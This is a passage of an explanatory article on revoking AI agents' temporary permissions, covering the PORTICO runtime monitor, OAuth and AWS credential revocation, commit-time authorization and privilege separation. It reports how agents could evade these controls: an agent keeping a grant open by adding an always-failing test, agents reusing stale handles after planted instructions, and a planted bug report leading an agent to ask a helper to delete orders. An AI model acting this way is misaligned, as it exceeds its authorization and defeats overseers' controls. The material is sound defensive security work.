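- This extra permission ends when the tests pass, when the subtask is complete or when the current phase of the work ends.
- The agent may never read `notes/packaging.md`, change the list of outside software that the project needs, or contact any network host.

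PORTICO turns the contract into initial permissions, grant rules, closing rules and prohibitions. It uses a separate catalogue to determine which file or service each tool call would affect and how. If it can't classify a shell command, it blocks the command or requires explicit approval.

When the agent requests the serialization file, PORTICO creates temporary handles, short references such as `g0001:r1`, and offers them to the model on its next turn, so each grant adds one turn. To read the file, the model must submit the right handle. PORTICO then checks its own records to confirm that the handle belongs to this task and to a grant that is still open, and that it covers this file and this action. Unlike a copied database token, a copied handle stops working once PORTICO closes the grant, because PORTICO checks the handle each time it is used.

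The example then runs as follows:

| Step | Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task starts | It offers the API file, its test file and the command to run the test |
| 1 | The model asks to read the packaging notes | It refuses, because the contract forbids this |
| 2 | The model requests the serialization file | It finds a matching grant rule and creates the handles |
| 3 | The model reads and edits the file through the handles | It allows both actions |
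| 4 | The tests pass | It closes the grant and withdraws the handles |
| 5 | The model submits an old handle | It refuses the stale use |
| 6 | The model asks for the packaging notes again | It refuses, as before |

A stale use is an attempt to use a permission after its grant has ended. The agent keeps its access to the API file throughout, so it can continue the job after step 4.

### The closure property

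Santos-Grueiro states the aim of revocation as a property of the agent's permissions over time:

for all *t* ≥ *c*, *α* ∉ *V*(*t*).

Here *α* is a permission, such as the right to edit the serialization file under grant `g0001`. *V*(*t*) is the executable set, which contains every permission the agent could successfully use on turn *t*. Turn *c* is the first turn after PORTICO has processed the closing event. The formula means that the permission is not in the executable set from turn *c* onward.

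Suppose the tests pass on turn 6. PORTICO processes the result before the model's next request, so *c* is 7. If the model submits the old handle on turn 7 or any later turn, PORTICO must refuse it.

The property still allows the agent to edit the file again under a later grant, which would create a different permission, *α*′, with its own handle and closing event. If both grants counted as the same permission, the agent could work on each file only once per job.

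To satisfy the property, PORTICO has to remove the handle from the list of actions the model sees and refuse the handle if the model submits it anyway. The refusal is necessary because the old handle remains in the conversation, where the model can still read it.

The proof goes turn by turn, starting with an executable set that contains only the initial permissions. Before each request, PORTICO applies any closing events, deletes the grants they close and rebuilds the set from what is left. Only a new grant can add permissions to the set, so a permission from a closed grant can't return without one.

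This argument holds only if PORTICO handles one request at a time, so an action already running when the grant closes needs separate treatment. The proof also applies to the contract as written, which may differ from what the task requires. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the packaging notes to a grant rule, PORTICO let the agent read them.

### Who can report that the work is done

PORTICO closes a grant only on events from sources it trusts. A passed test can close the grant because PORTICO runs the tests and reads the results itself. An authenticated decision by a person or a signal from the orchestrator (the program that moves the agent from one phase of the job to the next) can also close it. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO records the sentence as untrusted text and leaves the grant open.

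The agent's claim that it has finished the subtask may be wrong, or the agent may forget to make it. Text from the model also shouldn't be able to extend a grant, because an agent under an attacker's influence could then keep its access by writing that the tests still needed work.

Still, a false claim of completion would only close the grant early, which might stop the agent from finishing but wouldn't give an attacker more access. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) lets an agent's active permissions shrink freely during a session, but requires specified evidence before they grow and sets a ceiling that no evidence can raise. Under such a rule, a runtime could accept an early release from the model and, if the model releases nothing, close the grant when the test passes.

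The same paper warns that test results often come from the session that stands to gain from them. PORTICO reduces this problem by running the tests itself, but the agent may still be able to edit the test file. In the timeout contract, the agent can edit the API test but only read the serialization test. If the grant closed when the API test passed, the agent could easily keep it open by adding a check that always fails.

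Even if the agent can't change the test, it can keep the grant open by leaving the code broken, on purpose or because it can't fix the bug. The grant then lasts until the phase or the run ends, or until a person steps in. A time limit, which the example contract lacks, would keep a failed repair from holding the permission open for hours.

### What revocation changed in the tests

To measure the effect of revocation alone, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that never revokes permissions. It gives the agent the same initial permissions and the same grants on the same turns. He then had agents try to use their temporary permissions after the closing event.

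| Result | PORTICO | Same system without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the rereading test | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Late attempts to reread a file that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scripted late writes that succeeded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Late actions by a live model that succeeded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the scripted cases, a fixed sequence of calls obtained a handle, used it once legitimately and submitted it again after closure. In the live cases, Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open coding model, used a handle once and then received a planted instruction to reuse it. These cases covered writing files, changing the project's version-control data and sending data over the network.

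The figures show that PORTICO refused every late attempt, and that revocation didn't stop the agents from completing the ten tasks in the rereading test. The design made the results in the right-hand column almost certain, since a system that never revokes a permission will accept it later. The figures therefore can't show how often an agent would try to use a stale permission in ordinary work.

Another version tested whether it matters that the handles disappear from the model's view. It refused the same actions as PORTICO but kept showing the model a broad range of options. Neither version let a forbidden action through in 20 runs, so the security came from the refusals. It is uncertain whether hiding old options also reduces wasted attempts. The broad version blocked 84 proposals and PORTICO blocked 67, but in a further set of eight tasks the broad version blocked fewer, 39 against 48.

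All three of these systems, including the one without revocation, completed only 5 of those 20 runs. With a cruder filter, the agent completed all 20 but went outside the contract in 5 of them. A high completion rate can therefore include runs in which the agent used permissions that the task didn't justify.

### What the restrictions cost

Santos-Grueiro ran each of 37 coding tasks five times. With PORTICO, 161 of the 185 runs (87%) succeeded. With a static allowlist, which permits a fixed set of tools and paths for the whole run, 180 (97%) did. With only the initial permissions, 21% succeeded, so temporary grants recovered most of the work that starting with narrow permissions would have prevented.

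Revocation alone doesn't explain the difference between 0.87 and 0.97. Agents with the allowlist stayed within the contract in 92% of runs, while those with PORTICO always did, so some of the allowlist's successes may have depended on access the contract didn't permit. Santos-Grueiro's breakdown of failures in the main experiments attributes 30 runs to overcautious blocking around hostile text, 20 to grants that were too narrow, 15 to a missing option to request access and 15 to erratic behaviour by the model. It doesn't list early closure as a cause. Most of these failures occurred because the contract or its rules defined the work too narrowly.

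A check on real software projects gives a better idea of how much revocation itself lowers the success rate. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of project contract and model setup, while a version that kept permissions for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed grants too early, contracts that offered no trusted way to regain access, and models that didn't ask for a new grant. No PORTICO run went outside its contract.

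The effect on task completion varies by model. Qwen3-Coder completed all 14 contracts for real projects under PORTICO and under each of the five alternatives. It did nothing forbidden even with full access, so PORTICO had no violations to prevent. In a small test with three tasks per model, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three with or without revocation, while Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one in both conditions.

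### How far the results reach

The three main suites contain only 17, 37 and 14 tasks, which Santos-Grueiro constructed for the purpose. He ran each task five times, with the model set to make its output as repeatable as possible. The repeats show whether a result is reproducible, but they aren't independent samples. The 85 runs of the first suite produced no violations, but they are evidence from only 17 situations.

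The zero violations in the main suites also follow partly from how he scored them. The same contract defined both what PORTICO should refuse and what the scoring program counted as a violation, so the result mainly confirms that PORTICO enforced the contract. The tests of stale use are stronger on this point because he scored them against separate files that PORTICO never read.

Santos-Grueiro makes no claim about tools that bypass the monitor. If an agent can reach the production database through a connection PORTICO doesn't control, closing a handle has no effect on that connection. He also didn't test databases, browsers or online business software, so applying the results to the orders table is an extrapolation. The principle should carry over, but someone would have to work out which SQL commands change which tables and make sure every command goes through the monitor.

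Writing the contracts takes work too, and the paper doesn't measure how much, or whether two people would write the same contract for a task. Eight templates covered 70 tasks, which suggests that a team wouldn't have to write each contract from scratch. However, the same person designed the tasks and the templates, and an ordinary company's work may be less regular.

### Obtaining a fresh grant

Suppose the serialization tests pass and PORTICO closes the grant, but a later API test reveals that the serialization file sets the wrong default timeout. The agent then needs access to that file again. If the contract had kept the grant open until the end of the job in case this happened, the agent would have held the permission through all the other work.

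In PORTICO, the agent's request is enough to obtain the first grant under the contract, but reopening a closed grant also requires a new trusted event, such as a new phase, a new subtask from the orchestrator or a person's approval. Without this requirement, an agent following a planted instruction could regain access to the file by asking again on the next turn.

Whoever writes the contract can prevent some of these interruptions. If passing one test often leads to more edits, they can end the grant on a later event, such as passing the full set of tests. They can also split the work into two subtasks with a trusted event between them. If the agent keeps needing one neighbouring file, Santos-Grueiro recommends adding that file to the grant rule instead of widening access for the whole task.

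A new grant should authorize new work without reviving the old approval. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, the confirmation shown to the user states this. When something relevant changes, the system can also withdraw permissions while keeping the facts it has gathered and its record of spent uses, so the agent doesn't have to start over or regain those uses.

The system must also keep the conditions of different approvals apart. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* describes a trap that could arise with the orders table like this:

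1. The user approves a change to version 7 of the table.
2. A colleague changes the table, which is now at version 8.
3. The user approves the agent's change for version 8, then withdraws that approval.
4. The agent tries to make the change.

The approval for version 7 is still active but applies to an outdated table. The user has withdrawn the approval for version 8, which applies to the right table. If the system checks separately for an active approval and for one that matches version 8, it will find both and allow a change that no active approval covers. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition.

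An agent may not take a safe way to continue even when it has one. In the experiments where the owner changed an approval or its conditions partway through, 42 of each model's runs used a service that refused the outdated change but left a legitimate way to recover, such as refreshing an outdated fact or completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30 of these runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Claude Fable 5 recovered in 29, even though its provider refused to answer in 13 of the 42. The results suggest that adding a renewal option won't recover all the work lost to early closure, although these agents weren't asking PORTICO for a grant.

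In the database job, the contract could end write access at the first of four events: the monitor's test confirms the new column, the orchestrator marks the schema change as failed, the user withdraws approval, or 15 minutes pass. If the test passes at minute 4, access ends then. If the agent discovers at minute 30 that the column has the wrong type, the orchestrator can open a new schema change, and the user can approve it with a new 15-minute limit.

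If the job stops at minute 3 and resumes the next day, the time limit will have ended the old grant. The system should then check the table before it issues a new one, because the agent may already have added the column. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* would also have the system check whether the agent or the task has changed in a way that matters to the permission. If the company switched models overnight, or a colleague rewrote the plan, yesterday's approval may no longer justify giving the agent access today.

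## Revoking credentials, delegated access and actions under way

PORTICO can end a grant by refusing its own handles, because every tool call passes through it. The production database accepts anyone with a valid credential, so the agent's credential still works there after the schema change passes its test at minute 4. To end the agent's access there, someone has to change what the database accepts or wait for the credential to expire. Even then, a helper may still have its own credential, or another service may still carry out a request it accepted at minute 3.

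### Why hiding a tool leaves its credential working

A runtime hides a tool by leaving its description out of the model's next prompt. The tool's credential is stored elsewhere, often in a program that keeps running. For example, many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the runtime over standard input and output (STDIO). Under MCP, such a server should take its credentials from its environment, the values a process receives when it starts. If the runtime hides a database tool, the server still has the database password and will use it for any request that reaches it.

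Many credentials that agents use are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Hiding the tool may prevent some accidental calls, but the write access ends only when the database stops accepting the token.

### Who can end a token early

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without knowing the person's password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, which the program presents to the service. The server often also issues a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens. Each access token has one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as `orders:write`.

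RFC 7009 defines how a program can request that the authorization server invalidate a token. The request is a release if the model triggers it, and a revocation if the runtime sends it automatically whenever a schema change passes its test.

A success code from the authorization server doesn't prove that it revoked a token, because it sends the same code for tokens it doesn't recognise. A runtime that sends the wrong token therefore also appears to have succeeded. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Many services check an access token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. Zhu and Wang point out that revoking a token may not revoke tokens derived from it or stop work that a service has already accepted.

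RFC 7662 defines token introspection, which helps services that would otherwise receive no notice of a revocation. The service sends the token to the authorization server to check whether it is still active. If it does this for every request, a revocation takes effect at the next request. To save time, services often cache the result. A service that checks at minute 3 and caches the result for 5 minutes may accept the token until minute 8, even if the runtime revoked it at minute 4.

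With continuous access evaluation, the identity system notifies the service of changes, so the service doesn't have to query it. Microsoft Entra, which manages accounts and logins for companies, notifies participating services when, for example, an administrator disables an account or someone changes its password. The services then refuse the account's tokens, usually within moments but sometimes up to 15 minutes later. Because services can refuse a token early, Entra lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. But the notifications concern accounts and logins, so finishing a schema change doesn't trigger one. To end the agent's schema access at minute 4, someone would have to disable its account, which would also end its access to everything else.

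| Mechanism | Who must act | How long write access can survive after minute 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token with an expiry time | Nobody | Until the token expires |
| Short-lived cloud role | Nobody, unless an administrator wants to end it sooner | 11 to 56 minutes, for a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes |
| OAuth revocation | The runtime, by sending the token to the authorization server | Until the service learns of the revocation or the token expires |
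| Token introspection | The service, by asking about the token | After a revocation, until the service next asks |
| Continuous access evaluation | An administrator or the identity system, by causing an event | Up to about 15 minutes after the event; with no event, until the token expires |

None of these necessarily closes a database connection that is already open.

### Cloud roles and the minutes nobody needs

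In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a role is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. The program calls `AssumeRole`, a function of AWS's Security Token Service, and receives temporary credentials. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credential lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. The minimum lifetime `AssumeRole` accepts is 15 minutes (900 seconds), and the default is one hour.

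If a credential lasts for *L* minutes and the agent needs it for the first *w*, then

unneeded time = max(*L* − *w*, 0).

The schema change takes 4 minutes, so a 60-minute credential stays valid for 56 minutes longer than needed, and a 15-minute one for 11. The shorter credential cuts the unneeded time by about 80%, but the agent still needs it for only a little more than a quarter of its lifetime.

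The calculation assumes that the credential isn't renewed. AWS SDKs can fetch new role credentials automatically before the old ones expire, so a runtime that leaves this on can keep a "15-minute" permission active all day. The runtime has to stop renewing at minute 4 for the short lifetime to have any effect. The role may also let the agent obtain access that lasts longer. For example, if the agent can use the role to create database login tokens, it can create one at minute 14 and open a connection that outlasts both the token and the role credentials.

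An agent can't return AWS role credentials because AWS has no API call for doing so. The agent can delete its own copy, but any other copy works until the credentials expire. An administrator can end the agent's access sooner by having AWS deny every request made with credentials issued for the role before a chosen time. This also cuts off any other program that assumed the role before that time.

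A runtime could also end access before the 15-minute minimum by limiting when the permissions apply. AWS lets a program attach a session policy, which narrows a role for one session and can include a condition on the current time. If the policy allows database logins only until minute 6, the credential remains valid until minute 15 but can't be used for new logins in the meantime. That leaves 2 minutes of unneeded access instead of 11, but risks cutting off a change that takes longer than planned.

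### Can an agent give a scope back?

The Model Context Protocol makes it easier to start with few permissions and add more. In its list of changes for November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) includes incremental scope consent, which works like this:

1. The agent calls a tool, and the server finds that the access token lacks the necessary scope.
2. The server refuses the call with the error `insufficient_scope`.
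3. The runtime asks the authorization server for a token that includes the missing scope, usually with the user's consent.
4. The runtime repeats the call with the new token.

Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* describes the revision as the Model Context Protocol's biggest set of changes since June 2025. In that revision, *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) keeps authorization optional and defines it only for servers that use HTTP.

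There seems to be no matching procedure for giving a scope back. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of a call to a tool named `delete_production_database`. The user granted the `admin:write` scope three hours earlier, when connecting the server. The token is still valid and its scope is sufficient, so the call goes ahead, and the server has no standard way to require a person to confirm it first.

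A runtime can build its own procedure from OAuth's parts. After the schema change, it would obtain a token that can only read the orders table and revoke the one with `orders:write`. It would also have to deal with the refresh token, because if that still covers the write scope, the runtime can exchange it for another token with write access without asking the user. This works only if the authorization server supports these features, and a local server that takes a password from its environment has no scope to give back.

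### Passwords that the model has read

Suppose the agent can't log in at minute 1 and opens a configuration file to find out why. The file contains the database password, which is now part of the conversation.

Deleting the file or hiding the database tool at minute 5 doesn't remove that copy of the password. Other copies may also remain in the runtime's log, in a summary made to shorten the conversation, or in the instructions the agent wrote for a helper. Since nobody can be sure of finding every copy, the safe course is to change the password at the database.

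In PostgreSQL, changing a password stops new logins with the old one but doesn't close existing connections. The administrator has to change the password first and then close the agent's connections, because in the opposite order the agent could log in again between the two steps.

Changing a password that other programs also use will stop them working until someone updates them, which gives people a reason to put the change off. Microsoft warns that secrets shared by several agents make revocation slow and incomplete. Access is easier to revoke when an agent has its own account, because an administrator can change or disable that account alone.

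A token that expires in 11 minutes may not be worth replacing if the service can't revoke it, but a permanent password is always worth replacing. Other information the model has read, such as customers' addresses, can't be replaced. Zhu and Wang, like Santos-Grueiro, state that their system doesn't cover information the agent has already seen or disclosed.

### Work that continues after the agent stops

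Zhu and Wang give an example of a job that appears to have ended but can still have effects. The job puts a message in a durable queue, which survives restarts, and makes a reservation with an outside service. The program in charge then cancels the job, receives a successful reply, revokes the job's token and sees the process exit. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a finished transaction.

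The reply to the cancellation was accurate but incomplete. Both MCP and A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. Work that has already reached an outside service may be impossible to stop.

A **helper agent** that shares the parent's token loses access when the parent does. If the helper exchanged that token for a new one, someone has to know about the new token to revoke it.

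A **scheduled job** may hold no token until it runs. For example, the agent might schedule a job at minute 3 to fill in the new column at minute 30. If the scheduler logs in to the database with its own account, revoking every token the agent ever held would not stop the job. Someone must delete the job, or the database must check at minute 30 whether the original grant still covers it.

A **queued action** may already have passed its only permission check, so revoking access may not stop it. If the service allowed the request at minute 3 and access was revoked at minute 4, the service can still make the change at minute 10.

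Restoring a **checkpoint**, a saved copy of the agent's state, can bring back what the system removed after saving it. The checkpoint may contain a working token, a half-finished write and a record of the user's approval. Santos-Grueiro found that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, keeps an approval given during a pause with no expiry and no way to withdraw it. The system must therefore record what has ended somewhere that restoring the agent doesn't affect, such as in the database or the service that issues the agent's credentials.

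### Checking authority at the moment of the write

Santos-Grueiro's July 2026 paper, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examines the time between an agent's last check and the moment its action takes effect. In the main example, an agent has approval to deploy a new version of a program, but the owner withdraws the approval after the agent has prepared the deployment. The program and its destination haven't changed, so a check of their versions passes and the service installs the new version despite the withdrawal.

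An approval can also fail to cover an action even when nothing has changed. This happened in 12 of the 17 security advisories the paper examines. Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. OpenClaw ran an approved command in a different folder. Claude Code got approval for one fixed version of a plugin but installed the newest code from a branch with the same name.

The proposed remedy, commit-time authorization, requires the service that applies a change to check five things at that moment. For the orders table, they could be:

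- Grant: the user has approved adding this column and hasn't withdrawn the approval.
- Premises: the table is still at the version for which the user gave the approval.
- Dependencies: the backup that had to come first is complete.
- Binding: the command that arrived is the one the user approved.
- Eligibility: nobody has cancelled the part of the job that sent it.

The service may make the change if

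there is a justification *J* that meets all five conditions at that moment.

If the user withdraws one approval but another covers the whole change, the change can still go ahead. The service can't combine parts of different approvals, as with the two approvals for versions 7 and 8 earlier.

The service must also check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the user could withdraw the approval just after the check, and the service could still make the change.

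Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a separate service that stored support tickets. Five models each prepared a change to a ticket, and he then withdrew the approval either before or just after the final check. His implementation, CommitGate, checks the approval and then obtains a single-use pass, which the ticket service uses up in the same step that makes the change.

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after the check |
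|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ticket service checks the ticket's version | Change applied | Change applied |
| Client program rereads both services | Refused | Change applied |
| Separate recheck before the write | Refused | Change applied |
| CommitGate with a single-use pass | Refused | Refused |

All five let through a change with a valid approval. The models didn't affect these outcomes because they had already prepared the change when the approval ended. The 300 runs therefore show how each check works, not how often the problem arises. In every run, the withdrawal came before the approval service issued the pass, so the runs didn't test the gap between issue and use described earlier.

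CommitGate isn't essential, because a service can make the complete check itself. In another test, three services each handled four valid and four invalid changes. With no protection, they applied all 12 invalid changes, and with a simple recheck they applied 9. When the services made the complete check themselves, they applied none, and putting CommitGate in front of the same services did no better. All 12 valid changes went through in both cases.

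The test with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, is closer to ordinary use. LangChain can pause before a write and ask a person to approve it. In 23 runs, something relevant changed during that pause. LangChain then carried out all 28 approved writes without checking again, and the model had no chance to intervene. With the extra check, the system refused all 28.

A problem also arose without any outside change. All five models sent two writes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain applied the second write anyway in every case.

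Standard tests of agents can miss such errors. Santos-Grueiro reran three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. Four of the models still made the change in all of their runs, twelve in total. The official scoring program gave each of these runs full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

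The complete check took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate itself added less than one on average. Competition between agents added much more overhead. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen had to start again, because the first change made their approvals out of date. When all sixteen workers ran in one program, almost none could use a pass that lasted 100 milliseconds, because they typically waited 342 milliseconds between receiving a pass and using it.

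Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so they don't show how common these flaws are in general. The check protects only against changes to facts the policy lists. If the policy doesn't list the backup as a condition, the service will add the column even if there is no backup.

### Ending everything that depends on one grant

A check at the database stops the job when it tries to write at minute 30. But the user can't use that check at minute 4 to find out whether such a job exists or whether another service would let it through. Zhu and Wang's September 2026 protocol is meant to establish when nothing can still act under a grant, a state they call quiescence.

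The protocol considers a grant fully ended when these conditions hold:

- Nobody can issue new permissions under it.
- Every service that could apply a change refuses further changes under it.
- A record accounts for each relevant change that a service accepted before it began refusing.
- Each helper, job or message that depended on the grant has stopped, can no longer cause a change, or has switched to another valid grant.

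The wider system doesn't have to be idle, and the protocol doesn't undo earlier changes. Suppose the agent in the database example has scheduled its job for minute 30, and the user ends the grant at minute 4. The protocol has six steps:

1. The system that issues permissions records that the grant has ended and issues nothing more under it. The scheduled job still has the permission it received earlier.
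2. The system works out what depends on the grant, including the scheduled job.
3. Each service puts up a fence, a barrier after which it refuses any change under the old grant. If the database accepted a write just before its fence went up, it issues a receipt for that write.
4. The system accounts for every message that was on its way between services when the grant ended. The receiving service must have accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
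5. Each service returns a signed report on its fence, its receipts and any remaining work.
6. A program combines the reports into a verdict.

Step 4 is necessary because two services can both correctly report no remaining work while a message is in transit between them. Each message has its own identifier, and the identifiers of sent messages must exactly match those of messages with a recorded outcome. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

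The verdict can be "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If the scheduler still has the job and can run it, the verdict is "not quiescent". If the scheduler doesn't reply, the verdict is "indeterminate", however long the system waits. This rule is stricter than ordinary practice, where people often take a timeout to mean that the other side has stopped.

#### Helpers that work for two people

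Stopping everything that came from the old grant could end work that someone else has authorized. Suppose a helper is building a search index under grant *A* from one user, and grant *B* from another user would also be sufficient. The protocol records its sufficient grants as

{*A*}, {*B*}.

When grant *A* ends, the helper can continue if the system newly authorizes the same remaining work under *B*. Relabeling the work isn't enough, because the helper could then use *B* for something *B* doesn't cover. If the index requires approval from both users, the record is {*A*, *B*}, and the helper must stop when either grant ends.

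#### The test and its assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, all of which ended as they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, a separate process that had already scheduled a change confirmed receiving the order to cancel, then tried to make the change anyway.

| What the system did | Late changes |
|---|---|
| Only cancelled the job | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
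| Ended the grant but put up no fence | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Ended the grant and put up the fence | Refused in 2 of 2 |
| Did both, then restarted | Refused in 1 of 1 |
| Did both while another process still had old records open | Refused in 1 of 1 |

The comparison shows that the fence stops the late change. Revoking the grant at the issuer wasn't enough, because the process already had what it needed to make the change.

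A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 outcomes. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified and given matching digital fingerprints, so that the program could detect the errors only from the events themselves. The test ran entirely on local software, with harmless file entries standing in for real changes, and involved no real cloud provider, queue or database. It therefore shows that the protocol is consistent and can be programmed, but not that existing services can follow it.

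The proofs rest on eleven assumptions. Nine concern safety, and these seem the hardest to meet in practice:

- The system has a complete list of the services and message channels that the grant could reach.
- Every new permission under the grant comes from the same issuing system, so that it knows about each one.
- Each service can put up a fence and tell exactly which changes came before it.
- Each job and message carries a record of the grant it depends on.

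The last two of the eleven affect only whether the process finishes. They require every service to reply eventually and every message to reach some recorded end.

A "quiescent" verdict is impossible if a service can neither list its remaining work nor refuse old requests. Zhu and Wang note that OAuth revocation, MCP's task status and a queue's receipts each provide only part of what the verdict requires. A company that tried this with today's services would therefore probably get "indeterminate" most of the time. That result would still be useful if it showed which service couldn't report its remaining work.

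### What official guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) gives the most specific government advice. Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

According to an appendix on what organisations should do before they introduce agents, they should set privileges for each subtask and "revoke elevated rights immediately when finished". They should also replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. An ordinary expiry time can't do that precisely, so an organisation would need a system that revokes the credential when it detects completion.

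The main text adds several measures for keeping permissions from lasting too long:

- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.
- Check identity and permission at a central point for every request.
- Don't let agents change their own privileges.
- Don't let agents pass on permissions without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

The agencies explain the checks on every request with the example of a fictional support agent that keeps using permission decisions made when it started. An attacker who takes over one of its tools can reach customers' accounts because nothing rechecks those decisions.

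They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. By that standard, an agent probably shouldn't have write access to a production database with customers' orders in the first place.

AWS advises companies to revoke elevated permissions automatically when the operation is complete or the session expires. It suggests using its own access service or a custom program to do this, and reviewing permissions every quarter to find unused ones. It also warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever it gets an access error, because the added permissions tend to accumulate. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a minimal role, adding permissions for a particular workflow, and automatically returning the agent to the minimal role when the workflow is complete.

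The three sets of advice agree that elevated access should be temporary, but they use different units of work:

| Source | When elevated access should end | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and partners | When the subtask finishes | Minute 4 |
| AWS | When the operation is complete or the session expires | Minute 4, or the end of the session if nothing detects completion |
| Microsoft | When the workflow is complete | Minute 60, if the whole job counts as one workflow |

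A company could follow Microsoft's wording and still leave the agent with 56 minutes of write access it doesn't need. To avoid this, the company would have to treat the schema change as a separate workflow.

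## Giving each subtask its own narrow permissions

A company can run the schema change as its own workflow in a separate program, the helper. The helper gets write access to the production database, adds the column and exits. The agent that edits the documentation never has that access, so it has nothing to release at minute 4.

Programmers call this design privilege separation. Its best-known use is in OpenSSH, the remote login program whose check for dropped privileges appeared earlier.

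### How OpenSSH divides its work

Unlike a web server, an SSH server still needs root after opening its port, because it has to create a terminal for each user who logs in. It also needs its secret host key whenever it and the client renew their encryption keys, which can happen at any point in a connection. The code that handled a connection therefore used to keep root throughout, and an attacker who found a bug in that code could take over the machine.

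Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split this code into two processes in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*. A small process, the monitor, keeps root, while a larger one, the child, handles all the network traffic with almost no rights. The child runs under otherwise unused user and group IDs and can see only an empty folder in the file system.

When the child needs to do something that requires root, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor has a table of the requests it accepts at the current stage of the login, and it accepts some of them only once. If the child sends a request that the table doesn't allow, the monitor shuts down.

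The monitor also gives the child as little access as possible. To prove the server's identity, the child sends data to the monitor, which signs it with the host key and returns the signature, so the child never receives the key. When a user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes the child the open file descriptor. The child can then use that terminal but can't open others.

After a successful login, the child should have the user's rights, but it can't change its own IDs because it has given up root. It therefore hands its saved state to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which switches to the user's account and continues from the saved state.

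This is safer than raising and lowering privileges within one process. Unlike the Mahjongg game described earlier, OpenSSH's child has no saved ID that would let it regain privileges, so an attacker who takes it over can only send requests that the monitor's table allows. Reviewers also have less code to check closely, because a mistake in the child no longer gives anyone root.

According to Provos and colleagues, privilege separation limits the damage from known bugs in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after they had built the separation. They found no noticeable loss of speed. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

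The split limits which code can use root, but the monitor still has root for as long as the connection lasts. A schema change is an easier case, because the helper can exit as soon as the column exists.

### A helper for one schema change

In the database job, the steps could be:

1. The main agent writes the schema change as a script and tries it on a copy of the database. Its own account can't log in to production.
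2. The runtime shows the user the complete script. When the user approves it, the runtime saves the text as change 12, in a place where the main agent can't edit it.
3. The runtime starts the helper under a separate operating-system account and gives it a database credential that expires after 15 minutes.
4. The main agent sends the request "apply change 12". The helper runs the saved script, checks that the column exists and refuses any other request.
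5. The helper returns "applied" or an error code, closes its connection and exits at minute 4.
6. The runtime checks that the process has ended, revokes the credential and marks change 12 as used.

Step 3 needs a separate account because Unix protects a process's memory only from other users' processes. If both programs ran under one account, the main agent could use its shell tool to look for the password in the helper's settings.

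The helper can also set a narrower limit than the database can. In PostgreSQL, an account generally has to own a table to add a column to it, and the owner can also delete the table. A helper that runs only approved scripts can let an agent add a column without letting it delete the table, which no ordinary database permission can do.

An ordinary program is enough for this job. It has no prompt that an attacker could plant instructions in, and anyone can read its code to see what it will do. But some steps need judgment, such as filling in the new column from years of untidy delivery records. A helper for such a step would need its own language model, which would give it the usual weaknesses of an agent.

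Subagents in today's coding products don't provide this separation by default. They typically inherit the main agent's permissions, but this helper needs a permission that the main agent lacks.

### The confused deputy

Keeping the credential from the main agent doesn't help if the helper does whatever the main agent asks. Suppose the helper accepts any database command. The main agent reads a bug report with a planted instruction and asks the helper to delete all orders. The helper has permission to delete them, so it does.

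Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more authority than whoever is giving it instructions, and it uses that authority for the wrong purpose. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler could write to any file in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

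The compiler used a right meant for its own statistics to carry out a user's request. If it had tried to open the output file with the user's rights, the operating system would have refused to open it. Hardy concluded from the incident that capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier, were necessary. With a capability, whoever names a file must also supply the right to use it.

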